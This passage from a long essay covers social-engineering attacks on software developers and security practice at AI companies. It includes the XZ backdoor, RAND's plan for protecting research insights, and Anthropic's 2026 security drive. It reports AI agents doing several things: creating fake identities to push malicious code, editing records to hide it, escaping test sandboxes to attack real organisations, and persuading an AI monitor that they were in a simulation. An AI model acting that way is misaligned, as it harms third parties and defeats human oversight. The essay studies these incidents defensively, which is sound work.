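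Better training against deception at OpenAI wouldn't have stopped the Axios attack, because Saayman didn't work there. An AI company relies on thousands of packages whose maintainers it can't train. It can train its own engineers to choose packages carefully and configure these processes well, but that is closer to ordinary engineering than to recognizing deception.

### A security chore on a bad morning

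In September 2025, Josh Junon, who maintained some of the most popular JavaScript packages, got an email that appeared to come from npm and told him to update his two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that he followed the link on his phone and typed his password and a login code into a fake website that collected them. The attackers then added code for stealing cryptocurrency to 18 packages. Eriksen says in *We Got Lucky* that people download those packages about 2.6 billion times a week in total.

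Posting as junon on a discussion site, Junon wrote that he had been responsible for security at his employers and had taught colleagues never to click on links in security alerts. He called himself "hyper-vigilant". But he was stressed that morning and hurrying to get things off his to-do list, and he didn't read the whole email.

His experience even made some warning signs easier to explain away. He had worked with npm for 10 to 15 years and knew it had changed its approach to security several times, so a request to update an old setting didn't seem strange. The email came from npmjs.help instead of npm's real domain, npmjs.com, but he took it for a help site. Real organisations do use odd addresses. When he asked npm for help, the reply came from githubsupport.com, and in Germany he pays his television fee through a third-party website that took him "ages to vet".

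Other recipients had similar reactions. The blog post *We all dodged a bullet* rates the email ten out of ten as phishing and says that even the address wouldn't have stood out much. A friend of its author put the email off, thinking "oh I'll deal with this later". Waiting is a good defence against a short deadline because other recipients may raise the alarm first.

The attackers exploited Junon's conscientiousness as well as his haste, because the email asked him to take a security precaution. Training engineers to respond promptly to every security notice could make this kind of attack easier. It would be safer to teach them to ignore the link in a notice and open the website themselves, however urgent the notice seems.

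The same campaign caught a maintainer of DuckDB, a database program. Decipher's *Attack Compromises Popular NPM Packages* (2025) reports that the DuckDB team later thought the browser's failure to fill in the password should have been a warning. Junon hadn't been using autofill on his phone and had found it unreliable on other devices. He acknowledged that a more modern form of two-factor authentication, such as a security key, would have protected him.

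Junon also couldn't undo the damage quickly. Eriksen, whose company Aikido sells security software and alerted Junon to the attack, says that Junon was locked out of his account for nearly 12 hours and was so embarrassed the next day that he didn't want to go outside. But Junon had replied to Aikido promptly and admitted the mistake in public, which helped other people respond. An engineer who expects to be ridiculed or dismissed might wait until he is certain before reporting a mistake, and lose hours that his company needs.

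### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils is a set of file compression programs included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small improvements. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened from public emails and code changes.

Jia Tan's early contributions seem harmless even in retrospect. In April 2022, after Collin had accepted four of them, someone using an account called Jigar Kumar complained that he was too slow. In June, a message from the same account claimed that he had lost interest and that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, but that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role. About two weeks later, an email from another account, Dennis Ens,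 expressed sympathy about his health and suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Cox thinks the attackers probably invented both accounts to put pressure on Collin, because their email addresses don't appear anywhere else online, but nobody has proved this.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files disguised as test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems without logging in. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems by late March, when the developer Andres Freund discovered it.

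Open-source maintainers usually judge strangers by their code, which is sensible because they can examine the code and rarely meet the people. In this case the code was good, so Collin would have had no reason to distrust its author, however skilled he was at finding flaws. The clues were in people's behavior, and he could have asked who the impatient users were and whether they had ever used the program. But he was tired, their complaints about his slowness were partly true, and the person offering to help had been helping for months.

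A second opportunity to stop the attack came when Jia Tan released the malicious version. The package contained a modified file that wasn't in the public repository, but this alone wouldn't have looked suspicious because such packages normally contain a few extra files. The attack would have been much harder if the Linux projects had built the program directly from the repository, or if another maintainer had been required to check each release. Both precautions would apply to trusted colleagues too, so nobody would have needed to accuse Jia Tan of anything.

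A one-day waiting period wouldn't have helped, because the backdoor went unnoticed for almost five weeks. Freund noticed that logins were using too much processing power, and kept investigating until he found the cause. His technical skill did protect people in the end, but he found the backdoor only after it had been built, long after the attacker had won Collin's trust.

Collin kept some control. In a statement under his username, Larhzu, he says that only he had access to the project's main website, while Jia Tan had access only to the parts hosted on GitHub. He has been writing an article about how the backdoor got in and its lessons but hasn't finished it, so how the pressure felt to him must mostly be inferred from his emails.

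At an AI company, a similar case would be a contractor or new colleague who does excellent work for a year and then asks for wider access. His work shows that he is competent, but he should be able to copy model weights only if his job requires it. A manager can decide that without judging his character.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an open-source maintainer resisted pressure from fake identities used by an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks without a person directing each step. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given several agents a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed them to use the internet and switched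 off some safety filters.

The agent studied the project's maintainers and created several identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, but found no evidence of real harm. A member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it in an isolated environment, which is also how a job candidate should open a coding test.

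AISI credits good practice, human judgment and caution about AI-generated code, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. One refusal doesn't show that maintainers would usually refuse. The agent also worked faster than Jia Tan, since all the activity AISI found took place between 25 and 28 July. It had no long record of useful contributions, so the maintainer could reject its code without turning against a contributor he relied on.

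An agent with more time could presumably build a record of good contributions, and could do so in hundreds of projects at once. The need for two years of work, which is what Jia Tan put in, would then be much less of an obstacle to attackers, and maintainers would have to be more careful about trusting anyone because of such a record.

### Whether skill with code carries over

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who are good at finding flaws in code are also good at noticing deception. F-Secure compared departments rather than skill levels. The individual cases are a biased sample, because we mostly hear about developers who were fooled. The fake npm email was part of a wide campaign, and many skilled people must have deleted it.

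Still, the skill probably doesn't carry over very far. In the experiment with the holiday system, reviewers who found an ordinary bug weren't significantly more likely to find the security flaw in the same code, and deception is much less like an ordinary bug than a security flaw is. Unlike code, an attacker can also change his story as soon as the engineer hesitates. Junon knew every rule he broke, so another lesson on the signs of phishing would have taught him little.

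Technical knowledge is more useful for limiting the damage a mistake can do. Developers need little explanation of why a coding test should be run in a virtual machine, or why a security key won't work on a fake website. They can set up these precautions themselves, and are perhaps less likely to bypass them when they understand the reasons for them. A short course for engineers could therefore spend most of its time on the few requests that matter most: to run a program, to log in through a link, or to give someone more access. Engineers could practise one response to each request, to use with everyone, including people they trust.

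A company could run an inexpensive test of whether its engineers also need separate training in recognizing deception. It could give 200 engineers a piece of code with a planted flaw, then some weeks later have someone posing as a recruiter or supplier ask each of them to install a harmless program. If the engineers who found the flaw were just as likely to install the program as those who missed it, the company would know not to excuse its best code reviewers from the deception training.

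## RAND's plan for protecting research ideas that people carry in their heads

Most of the attacks on developers required the victim to do something, such as run a program or type a password into a fake website. An attacker who wants a research idea may only need the victim to talk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, sets out what an AI company would have to do to keep its ideas from leaking. RAND had published a similar plan for model weights in 2024.

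Better methods are worth a lot of money. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, they halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given standard. At that rate, a company with two-year-old methods would need about eight times as much computing power as a company with the latest ones.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use that model immediately. A stolen technique is of little use to a thief who lacks the computers, data and engineers to apply it, though he could still sell it. But a thief who has those resources can use the technique to improve every model he trains from then on.

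Weights are also easier to secure than ideas. They are enormous files, and RAND's earlier plan keeps them on servers and off laptops from the second of its five security levels upward. A company can't confine its ideas that way. Some are too complicated to carry away easily, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but the most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the most complicated. RAND's experts pointed out that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

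A glance at a screen may also reveal sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which hired hackers tried to collect such information at 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

### What the experts feared most

RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They considered 44 ways of stealing an idea. The plan for weights didn't include six of these, among them elicitation, reading over someone's shoulder and learning secrets from former employees.

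For each method, the experts judged which attackers could carry it out, from a hobbyist with $1,000 to a government operation with $1 billion. They thought every class of attacker could readily exploit people and careless procedures. They worried most about human intelligence, which means getting information from or through people. It includes bribery, blackmail, seduction and getting a spy hired, but the experts also worried about honest employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk.

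Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say AI researchers are easy targets for elicitation because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details of their work are secret. Conferences also give strangers a natural reason to ask technical questions, often over dinner or drinks, when people are less careful.

The ranking is plausible, since anyone who can afford a conference ticket can ask a question. But it rests on expert opinion, and readers can't tell how strong that opinion was because the appendix the report cites for the full scores doesn't contain any. The experts were also judging what attackers could do, not counting how ideas have actually leaked.

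### Where training fits in the five levels

RAND's plan has five security levels, each meant to stop stronger attackers than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists what each level adds for staff and omits the many technical measures.

| Level | Attacker | New training or guidance | New rules for staff (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None | Sign an agreement not to disclose insights |
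| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Security awareness and OPSEC | Share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | What each compartment covers and what may leave it | Use no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | A hundred people with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Advice on what is safe to publish or post | Get approval for foreign travel and disclose relationships that could put them under pressure |
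| 5 | A thousand people with years, up to $1 billion and a state's help | None | Never discuss insights outside approved places |

A compartment is a set of secrets that only named people may see. The company trains employees when they get access to a compartment, and periodically after that, on what information may leave it and how to report a suspected violation. This training is narrower than the awareness training at level 2, which is an advantage because Bullee and Junger's review found that narrowly focused training against social engineering worked better.

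The plan gives very little detail about the level 2 training, although it is the measure most directly aimed at the careless talk that worried the experts. Researchers must take it so that they are "generally aware" that adversaries may want their ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say how long it should last, what people should practise or how a company would know that it had worked. More than half of the employees in San Diego clicked on a phishing link at least once in eight months, although they were presumably aware that phishing existed.

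From level 4 on, the plan relies mostly on restricting what people do and know. A researcher who has never seen a training recipe can't reveal it in conversation, even if she misjudges the person she is talking to.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary Dr. Chen, who helps choose a model's training data. She needs to know how well another team's secret recipe works with different kinds of data. In a company with no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, without the recipe itself. At level 3, a similar summary goes through a monitored channel, which triggers an alert because nothing has passed between those two compartments before. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works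 on the recipe.

The team leader at level 2 worked out what the other person needed and provided only that, which is a skill a company could teach. Nobody knows how much such teaching would reduce leaks. RAND set the levels partly by comparing the experts' ratings of the attacks with their ratings of the defences, and it calls the result a rough tool. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels, but they could all be wrong about the value of OPSEC training.

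### Saying more than you realise

To keep a secret in conversation, people first have to notice when they are giving it away. Psychologists have tested whether people notice in experiments on interviewing informants. Many of these experiments use a technique named after Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War and was known for his friendly conversations with them.

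*Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) describes five tactics. The interviewer is friendly, asks few or no questions, talks as though he already knows most of the story, makes claims for the other person to confirm or deny, and shows no interest when he hears something new.

In a typical experiment, participants learn details of an imaginary terrorist attack and then talk to an interviewer, often by phone. They play an informant who has to reveal some information, but not too much. Afterwards, the researchers compare how much new information the participants revealed with how much they thought they had revealed.

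People who were asked direct questions overestimated how much they had revealed. People interviewed with the Scharff technique underestimated it, both in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* and in a 60-person study in the dissertation *Eliciting human intelligence*. CREST explains that people assume an interviewer who asks explicit questions knows very little. When an interviewer seems to know nearly everything, people probably don't count much of what they tell him as new.

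May and Granhag had interviewers open some calls by announcing that they already had most of the important information, and others by simply talking about what they knew. Participants who heard the second opening thought the interviewer knew more, and they looked less actively for gaps in the interviewer's knowledge.

The technique doesn't always produce more information than direct questions. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, the two approaches produced the same amount. The police magazine Blue Line describes a study in which officers trained in the technique learned no more about an attack than untrained officers did, though the trained officers were better at hiding what they wanted to know.

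But even when the technique produced no extra information in the study of small groups, people still underestimated their own contribution and overestimated how much other members of their group had revealed. A researcher who makes the same mistake may see little point in keeping quiet about something she thinks her colleagues have already revealed.

These participants were very different from AI researchers. In the first of May and Granhag's experiments, 42 of the 60 were psychology students, and they had 20 minutes to learn their story. A researcher has known her work for years and could lose her job by revealing it, so she might be more careful. But the participants knew they were dealing with an interviewer and had to hold something back, while a researcher chatting at a conference may not realise anyone is trying to get information out of her.

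### A briefing that didn't help

In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter‐interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) tested whether advising people on how to handle an interviewer would help. They told half of 120 participants to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew, and to offer information that the interviewer seemed to have already. The advice did not lead them to reveal more of what the interviewer already knew. They revealed an average of 1.62 such items, compared with 1.65 for participants who had received no advice.

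When they faced the Scharff technique, participants who had received the advice tried more strategies for resisting it. They seem to have remembered the advice but been unable to follow it. That isn't surprising, because the advice depended on judging what the interviewer knew, and the technique distorts that judgment. The participants also received only a briefing, and Rantamäki and colleagues recommend testing more thorough training.

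Most participants in these experiments had to reveal something. A researcher at a conference can decline to discuss the subject, which is easier, and this experiment does not rule out that people can learn to do that.

Still, the public evidence that training helps people keep secrets is thin. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* observes that researchers have mostly studied how interviewers can get more information, and less often what makes people disclose it. Police and intelligence services have an obvious reason to want research on getting information. Governments teach people with security clearances to resist elicitation, and RAND cites a US government guide on the subject, but a guide can't show whether people who have read it give less away. An agency that had measured this might well keep the results secret, because poor results would tell adversaries where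 to try.

Measuring whether training works is also difficult, but a company could adapt one of RAND's level 4 measures. In that measure, the company plants slightly different versions of a secret in different places so that it can trace a leak to its source. To test its training, it could give each of 100 researchers a different invented detail about a project and let half of them practise resisting elicitation. Someone posing as a fellow researcher could then try to draw the details out at a conference. Staff would have to agree to such tests in advance, but the company would learn what people had given away, which they can't reliably report themselves.

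### Why a method failed

Suppose a researcher from an AI company is standing by her poster at a conference, and a friendly man from another institution asks about training a model on easy texts before difficult ones, a method that isn't on the poster. He says his group never got it to work and wonders whether hers had the same trouble.

"We did," she says. "It looked great on small models, but the gain had vanished by ten billion parameters, so we went back to random order and put our effort into filtering the data."

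The man now knows that the method's good results on small models are misleading. A rival might otherwise have paid for a large test to learn this. He also knows roughly how large a model he would need to see the problem, and what the company chose to work on instead. Revealing this doesn't feel like giving away a secret, because the method failed and the company isn't using it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' description of algorithmic insights includes knowledge of what doesn't work. If a rival has ten ideas, only one of which is good, and each takes a month to test, testing them in random order will turn up the good one after 5.5 months on average. That falls to 3.5 months if people at conferences have already told the rival that four of the others failed.

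A trained researcher who is asked about her company's methods might say, "I can't talk about what we have or haven't tried, but I'm happy to go through anything on the poster." This is polite and true, and it gives the questioner something else to discuss. She also has to say it about methods her company has never tried. If she says "we never looked at that" whenever it's true and refuses to answer only when it isn't, the questioner can infer from her refusals which methods the company has tried.

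He may then stop asking questions and instead remark that he heard the gain disappeared at two billion parameters, which she may want to correct. Or he might mention several things he knows about her company's work, so that one more detail seems harmless, and look bored when she supplies it. These are versions of Scharff's tactics. The same reply works against all of them because she can give it without working out how much he knows.

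Afterwards she could tell the security team who asked her questions. She should report the subjects they discussed, not just her impression of whether she gave anything away, because such impressions are unreliable. One question means little, but the team might discover that the same man had asked three of her colleagues about other parts of the project.

A company could prepare her for this in half an hour by having someone go through what is already public, then play the friendly stranger while she practises her reply. The best time is probably a few days before the conference, because the telephone warning at Twente seemed to help after one week but not after two. A company that can move about 150 product engineers to security work, as Anthropic did in 2026, can spare half an hour for each person it sends to a conference.

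Practising a reply should work better than a warning to be discreet, since a warning didn't stop the Dutch shoppers from disclosing their details. The researcher could have sincerely agreed to protect the company's secrets without thinking of a failed experiment as one.

### An engineer who means to steal

Training can help only people who want to keep the secret. In February 2025, the US Department of Justice announced further charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over an alleged plan to steal AI technology. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who don't name him, say he was accused of uploading his employer's technical information and then leaving to start a technology company. Someone who does that already knows the information is valuable, so teaching him why he should protect it would make no difference.

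Most of RAND's measures against employees who might steal secrets are at level 3. Software monitors for attempts to send secret files outside the company and for unusual changes in what an employee opens. Dividing information into compartments limits how much any one person can take. Training may help a little by teaching colleagues how to report something odd, though they would have to notice it first.

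None of this erases what an engineer remembers when he moves to a competitor. Many people who leave don't intend to steal anything, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they may not realise that what they know is a company secret. RAND's plan includes a formal exit procedure to remind them of their obligations. The reminder would be more useful if it specified which ideas they must not pass on.

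Ideas can also leak without anyone deciding to share them. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it. Training engineers can't do much about that, so the company has to limit what the assistant can read.

### What secrecy costs

RAND considers the precautions at the first two levels a small burden. At level 3 they begin to slow people down, and at levels 4 and 5 they change how the company works. At level 5, employees can't do any secret research from home, and some might have to live on site.

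Compartments are especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. Dr. Chen's summary answers the question she asked, but if the full recipe would have shown her that it was the wrong question, she and the other team's leader may never find out.

Even the informal version takes time. Suppose 300 researchers each ask another team one question a week, and going through managers adds an hour of staff time per question. That takes 300 hours a week, or the working time of seven or eight full-time employees. Giving each researcher an hour of OPSEC training once a year would take 300 hours a year. This makes training attractive to a company in a hurry, but it isn't evidence that training can replace need-to-know sharing.

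The experts disagreed about whether the protection offered by the stronger measures was worth the disruption. Both sides generally accepted that the measures were expensive and that they were necessary for security. Only one of the 20 experts was listed as an expert in AI research, so the people who would have to work under these rules had little say.

Secrecy hurts other researchers too. If the man at the poster was honest, his group may spend months repeating an experiment that her company knows will fail. He may also tell her less next time, since researchers share their failures partly because others do the same. A company whose staff never answer such questions could learn less at conferences.

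Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each company to decide which ideas to protect. Some ideas could make weapons easier to build, while others might mainly improve medical reasoning, and people disagree about whether general improvements in AI should spread. Some ideas give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before somebody else discovers them, so there is little point in restricting a whole team's conversations to protect them.

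A short list of protected subjects would reduce these drawbacks, and researchers would remember it more easily in conversation than an instruction to be careful about everything. The company would have to update the list as ideas became public, or people would start to ignore it. Researchers also need to know that secrecy rules don't stop them from reporting a danger. RAND puts protection for staff who report security concerns at level 2, alongside OPSEC training, and the same course could cover both.

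## Anthropic's move of about 150 product engineers to security work in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about 150 product engineers off their usual work to strengthen its defences. This is the closest thing on record to a test of how quickly engineers at a frontier AI company can learn security, although Anthropic's aim was to make its systems safer, not to study how people learn.

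### Two part-timers and two leaks

At one point in 2022, Anthropic's entire security team was Jeffrey Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that this was nerve-racking. He left in 2022, but understood that by February 2024 the team had grown to a few dozen people and would soon double. Even so, he guessed that most AI labs were between the second and third of RAND's five security levels, which wouldn't fully protect them from well-funded criminals, let alone governments.

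A few dozen specialists can't check everything their colleagues upload. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that anyone could open close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog. The files included a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Claude Mythos, plans for a private retreat for European chief executives, and a file whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

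The software behind the blog made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error. Someone uploading a picture for a blog post would have had to ask who else could open it, which is the sort of question Schneier asked about the ants. Keeping files private by default would have made that question unnecessary.

Five days later, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported a second leak. Anthropic had apparently uploaded the original source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, to npm when it released a new version, instead of uploading only the finished program. About 500,000 lines became public. They contained no model weights or customer data, but a competitor could use them to learn how the software around the model works. A similar mistake had exposed an early version of the tool in February 2025.

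Roy Paz, a security researcher whom Fortune consulted, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the checks ran as intended and still let through the same kind of mistake the company had made a year earlier.

### What the engineers did

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences. The security team began directing the effort in early April, and it took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic gives three reasons for it: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, employees were using AI agents on a scale that the usual access controls weren't designed for, and new infrastructure was appearing faster than a fixed amount of security work could cover. The company doesn't mention the leaks in the two weeks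 before the effort began, so it's unclear whether they influenced the decision.

About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, so some of them may have done little security work. Researchers also moved temporarily from training new models to working on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

Ladish's example of a 2022 attack on the chipmaker Nvidia helps explain the technical measures. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group of hackers, got in by deceiving people. They then moved from system to system and stole source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees, all without needing advanced hacking tools.

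Anthropic's measures would obstruct a group like that at several points. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, so an attacker who takes over an engineer's account is less likely to reach anything valuable. Anthropic also made its internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, so an intruder on one machine can't as easily pose as another.

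Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, because an attacker who reaches the model weights still has to transfer them out. It also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where its programs run, and logged more activity on its machines so that staff could see unexpected behaviour.

These measures still help after an attacker has fooled an engineer. But an engineer could carry out most of them by following a list of instructions.

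Each team had to meet what Anthropic calls "strict exit criteria" before returning to its earlier work. Anthropic says most teams had met them by early summer, but it doesn't say what the criteria were, how many teams missed them or who checked. If a team met a criterion such as "no account on this list has standing access", a manager would know the accounts were fixed but would learn very little about the people who fixed them.

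The post describes engineering work but mentions no training programme and no measure of how staff thought about security before or after the drive. Anthropic may have held classes without mentioning them. The engineers probably also learned a good deal from the work itself, as Lipner and Howard believed Microsoft's engineers did in 2002. But completed work, such as switching off an old service, does not show how much they learned.

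If all 150 engineers stayed for 11 weeks, the security work took about 33 person-years. A half-day class for everyone would have added about 0.3 person-years. Giving the class to a randomly chosen half of the teams would have taken less time, and Anthropic could have compared the design reviews the two groups wrote after returning to product work.

### A freeze on training tasks

Anthropic called a second halt in April. Its models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, which it calls reinforcement learning environments. Some of these tasks had faults that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and the company was making new tasks faster than it could check them. It therefore froze all changes for about a month and asked the people who had built the tasks to test and repair them.

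During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken instructions. Models could train on a flagged task again only after someone had fixed it and it had received a new certificate. The freeze is a little more informative than the security drive, because Anthropic published at least one figure for what it found.

But the company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer. It doesn't say whether those reviewers were busy, overconfident or badly briefed. In response, it tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning and said it expected the people who build the tasks to help make the warnings more accurate. Both changes could work even if reviewers get no better at judging suspicious tasks.

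### The connection that nobody checked

In four incidents during 2026, Claude models taking hacking tests used an internet connection left open by mistake to break into the systems of real organisations.

Outside partners build some of these tests. Anthropic said on 30 July that partners offer more varied scenarios than it could create alone, and an independent view of its models. The test environments weren't supposed to have an internet connection. In September, Anthropic said that one partner had built the tests in all four incidents.

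Anthropic acknowledges in the August post that its drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For the most part, only the configuration of the environment kept a model inside one of these tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

The first incident happened in January, before the drive, and others followed in April and June. The company believes that none of them would have happened if the partner's environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. At the time of the later incidents, engineers elsewhere in the company were setting Anthropic's own clusters to block outbound traffic as part of the drive, but nobody had applied the same precaution to the partner's machines.

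### A broken rule or an unexamined assumption

The partner broke a rule, because the environments had a connection when they should have had none. Anthropic's own mistake looks more like an unexamined assumption that the partner's environment matched its description. Anthropic had no adequate process to check this.

The instructions to the models made the same assumption. They told Claude it had no internet access and didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. When Claude reached real websites anyway, the false statement may have led it to question whether they were real. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense if someone has set up the network wrongly, while the statement becomes false and misleads whoever relies on it. The change removes an assumption, as Yudkowsky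 would recommend.

Anthropic arguably did break a well-known rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, lists defence in depth as the first principle in its *Foundational Security Practices*. This means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one doesn't compromise the system. A test that relied on its configuration alone didn't follow this principle.

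But a principle that general only helps people who notice when it applies. The code reviewers who missed the negative number had a similar difficulty. The Forum's list even recommends clear acceptable-use policies for outsiders who test models. Such a policy might control what the testers do with the model, but it wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to check what the model could do to strangers.

Anthropic had considered that models might escape, and since developing Mythos it had used its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments it ran. It seems not to have considered the same risk in environments that another company ran. This gap is easy to leave because each company can assume the other has checked.

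The 150 product engineers probably had nothing to do with these tests, so it would be unfair to blame them. Security specialists helped decide what the drive should cover, which suggests not expecting too much from a security mindset, since people who think carefully about attackers every day can still fail to ask about someone else's system.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records two days later. A specific example led people to look for a danger they hadn't thought of during months of general security work, which fits Braz and colleagues' advice to teach with concrete attacks.

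### Rules for the next test

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Before each test, the organisation should confirm that the environment is sealed and have the model try to break out, under close supervision, with no internet connection, and preferably inside a second sealed environment. It should also check that the task is possible, because a model that can't complete a task as intended often looks for other ways to do it. The instructions should state which systems the model may touch, and a monitor should watch each run and alert a person if the model touches any others.

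These rules add layers, but the layers may not be independent, just as the seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's example were not. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the record of its most serious incident, the monitor missed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning persuaded the monitor, which is also an AI system. Anthropic reports that its other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

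Anthropic made a mistake similar to the monitor's. In July it concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it accepted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". An investigator with a security mindset would be slow to take the word of the party under investigation. Anthropic attributes the error to wanting to inform the public quickly. That was a respectable aim, but findings published in a hurry should also have been more cautious.

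### Questions from Congress

US Representative Greg Casar had written to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents and received a reply two weeks later. Casar (2026) wrote again on 2 September to call the reply insufficient, complaining that Anthropic had withheld the logs he had asked for and hadn't fully answered most of his questions.

Several of those questions would help show whether anyone had been thinking about the danger. He asked whether people inside or outside Anthropic had warned of such an incident. He also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, an outside firm, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs, if anyone collected them. A log of outbound traffic from a supposedly sealed environment should be empty, so anyone who opened it could have spotted the problem, even without training.

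Anthropic told Casar that the earliest of the three incidents it had disclosed by then took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar argued that nothing in the company's reply suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could now say that there had been only three.

There had been four incidents. A week after his letter, Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which it had found in August while gathering records for an outside review. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed a whole set in which the models also had internet access. It then ran a first pass over about 481 million records, had Claude look more closely at the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

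Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents it disclosed in July, because they took place in a partner's environment where someone had left the connection open. Yet in the same post it blames "a failure of operational security", by which it seems to mean a failure to run tests securely rather than to keep secrets. Both statements can be true only if a company's internal security doesn't include checking the places where it sends its most dangerous models. That definition seems too narrow for an outsider trying to judge how Anthropic's staff think.

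Anthropic has also changed its account of how far the open connection explains the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a claim it later walked back. In its September assessment, Anthropic put more of the blame on the models' behaviour, but still maintained that properly closing off the connection would have prevented all of the incidents.

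The company partly met Casar's request for evidence by publishing the full record of the most serious incident. It also reported that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied closely. Outsiders can examine the record themselves, but they mostly have to rely on the company's own tests for the claim about safeguards.

### A warning that went nowhere at OpenAI

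Casar's letter also mentions an episode at OpenAI that reveals more about staff than anything in Anthropic's posts. An OpenAI team had noticed the company's models communicating without permission as early as late May, before the models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had escalated the significance of this.

The team managed the monitoring, one of the three activities that Schoenmakers and colleagues described, but failed after that. Either people misjudged how much the anomaly mattered, or they judged it correctly and didn't tell anyone who could act. The second problem is probably easier to fix with training. Engineers can learn to report something strange before they have decided whether it is serious, as employees in one of the phishing trials did with suspicious emails.

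OpenAI's remedy relies less on people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the AI companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Anthropic's block on outbound traffic is a preventative control, so his criticism applies better to the tests than to Anthropic's own clusters.

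The Frontier Model Forum recommends, in only one line of a long list, that its members run "employee training and awareness programs on insider threats" so that colleagues hold each other to account. It doesn't suggest what the training should contain or how long it should last. The recommended training is also narrower than the awareness and OPSEC training at RAND's second level.

Most of the Forum's other recommendations take decisions away from individuals. For example, it recommends that at least two administrators cooperate on any critical operation, which guards against carelessness as well as theft. In March, such a rule might have required a second person to approve the release that put Claude Code's source on npm, though that person would still have had to check the package's contents.

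### Reviews since October

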